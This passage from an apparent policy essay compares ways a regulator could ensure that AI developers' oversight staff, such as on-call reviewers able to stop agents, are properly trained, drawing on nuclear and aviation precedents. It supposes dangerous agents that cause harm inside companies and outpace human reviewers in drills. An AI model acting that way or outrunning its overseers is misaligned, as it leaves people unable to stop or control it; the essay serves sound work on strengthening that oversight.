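| Advisory review | Gaps the company is glad to fix, such as missing emergency contacts | About 30 days, but the company needn't wait | A few people who know training and emergency response |
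| Approval for named posts above a capability threshold | The same gaps, and faults the company would rather keep, such as weak authority to stop a system | Up to 30 days' delay if the company files late | The same, plus people who can judge capability tests and defend a refusal |
| Industry academy under a regulator's supervision | Mistakes that other developers have already made | Years to set up, then regular visits | Enough to judge the academy's standards and check its work |
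| Individual examinations | People who miss harmful records or can't use the stop control | About ten hours per person for each test, and months to write the first one | Examiners who can turn real incidents into new tests |
| Training evidence in a safety case or audit | Gaps between what the company claims its staff can do and what they do in drills | Little extra if the company must write a safety case anyway; an audit comes afterwards | Broad knowledge of AI safety, and someone who understands training |

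Advisory review would be the quickest to start, and OpenAI's proposal for testing models shows how it could put some pressure on developers. The regulator could comment on the training plan by a deadline, and the developer could publish a summary of the comments and its answers. A developer that refused to let its on-call reviewer act without a manager's approval would have to defend that in public, though it could still publish a vague answer and change nothing.

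Requiring approval only for named posts would limit the regulator's veto to the few people whose decisions matter most. These would include the on-call reviewer and perhaps whoever gives agents internet access and whoever decides when to warn outsiders. The requirement would begin when a model could do something especially dangerous, such as break into well-defended computer systems. It should apply before staff use the model widely inside the company, because agents can do harm long before a public release.

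Companies would not need a new approval for every model. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for licence applications that closely resemble existing ones and involve no significant gain in capability, and a regulator could treat training plans the same way. But this would give a developer a reason to describe its new model as similar to the old one, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. The regulator would therefore need to see the capability tests and judge for itself how similar the models are.

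Several people have looked to nuclear power and aviation for a model of an industry body. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that voluntary bodies can use developers' expertise to reduce risk. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing body, suggests learning from how both industries share information on incidents. An academy could teach all companies the lessons of one company's incident, and could sell newcomers a ready-made course. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that new reactor companies are already asking INPO for help with operator training.

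Camacho's report also shows how such a body can lose influence over an industry. The chair of the NRC told him that INPO's checks are far more intrusive than the NRC's own, but companies don't have to join. Of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors, only one belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. The NRC has justified plans for fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. An AI regulator might similarly come to rely on an academy while new companies stay out of it.

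A law could require developers above a certain size to join the academy, but it would also have to stop the academy from being lenient with the companies that paid for it. ARI's safeguards for private assessors would help. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no assessor could depend too heavily on one developer for its income. Developers might still be reluctant to tell their rivals how their oversight had failed.

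Individual examinations would test the person instead of the plan. Lohn notes that pilots and nuclear operators must pass tests and complete a minimum number of supervised hours. Hours are a poor measure for oversight staff, because a thousand hours with one model may be of little use with the next. The examiners' workload would be manageable. If eight companies each had 15 people in named posts and retested them for three new models a year, ten-hour examinations would take 3,600 hours, or about a year's work for two people. Writing the tests would take much longer. Examinations also would not reveal whether the workload is reasonable, so the state could license an excellent reviewer who then gets nine alerts an hour, more than anyone could handle properly.

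A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a developer's safety case depends on the on-call reviewer stopping a dangerous agent within ten minutes. In 20 unannounced drills, reviewers stop the agent in time 17 times, but take more than half an hour in the other three. The regulator can then ask what an agent could do in half an hour. The company might respond with more practice, a second reviewer or an automatic block. Because this approach doesn't assume that training is the answer, it suits people who would rather spend the money on safer systems.

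Training may get little attention when it is reviewed as part of a broader assessment or audit. An assessor with several hundred pages to read on a model's capabilities may skim the four pages about the staff who monitor it, and an annual audit may come months after those staff have started work. The regulator could require a few figures that are hard to overlook, such as drill results. ARI has already proposed that developers report what share of their AI systems' research output people examine.

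Those figures would also need to expire. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, an assessor would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, and a regulator could likewise stop accepting drill results that new models had made obsolete. Twenty quick responses to one model's agents in drills are weak evidence that operators could keep up with the next model's agents if those agents work ten times as fast.
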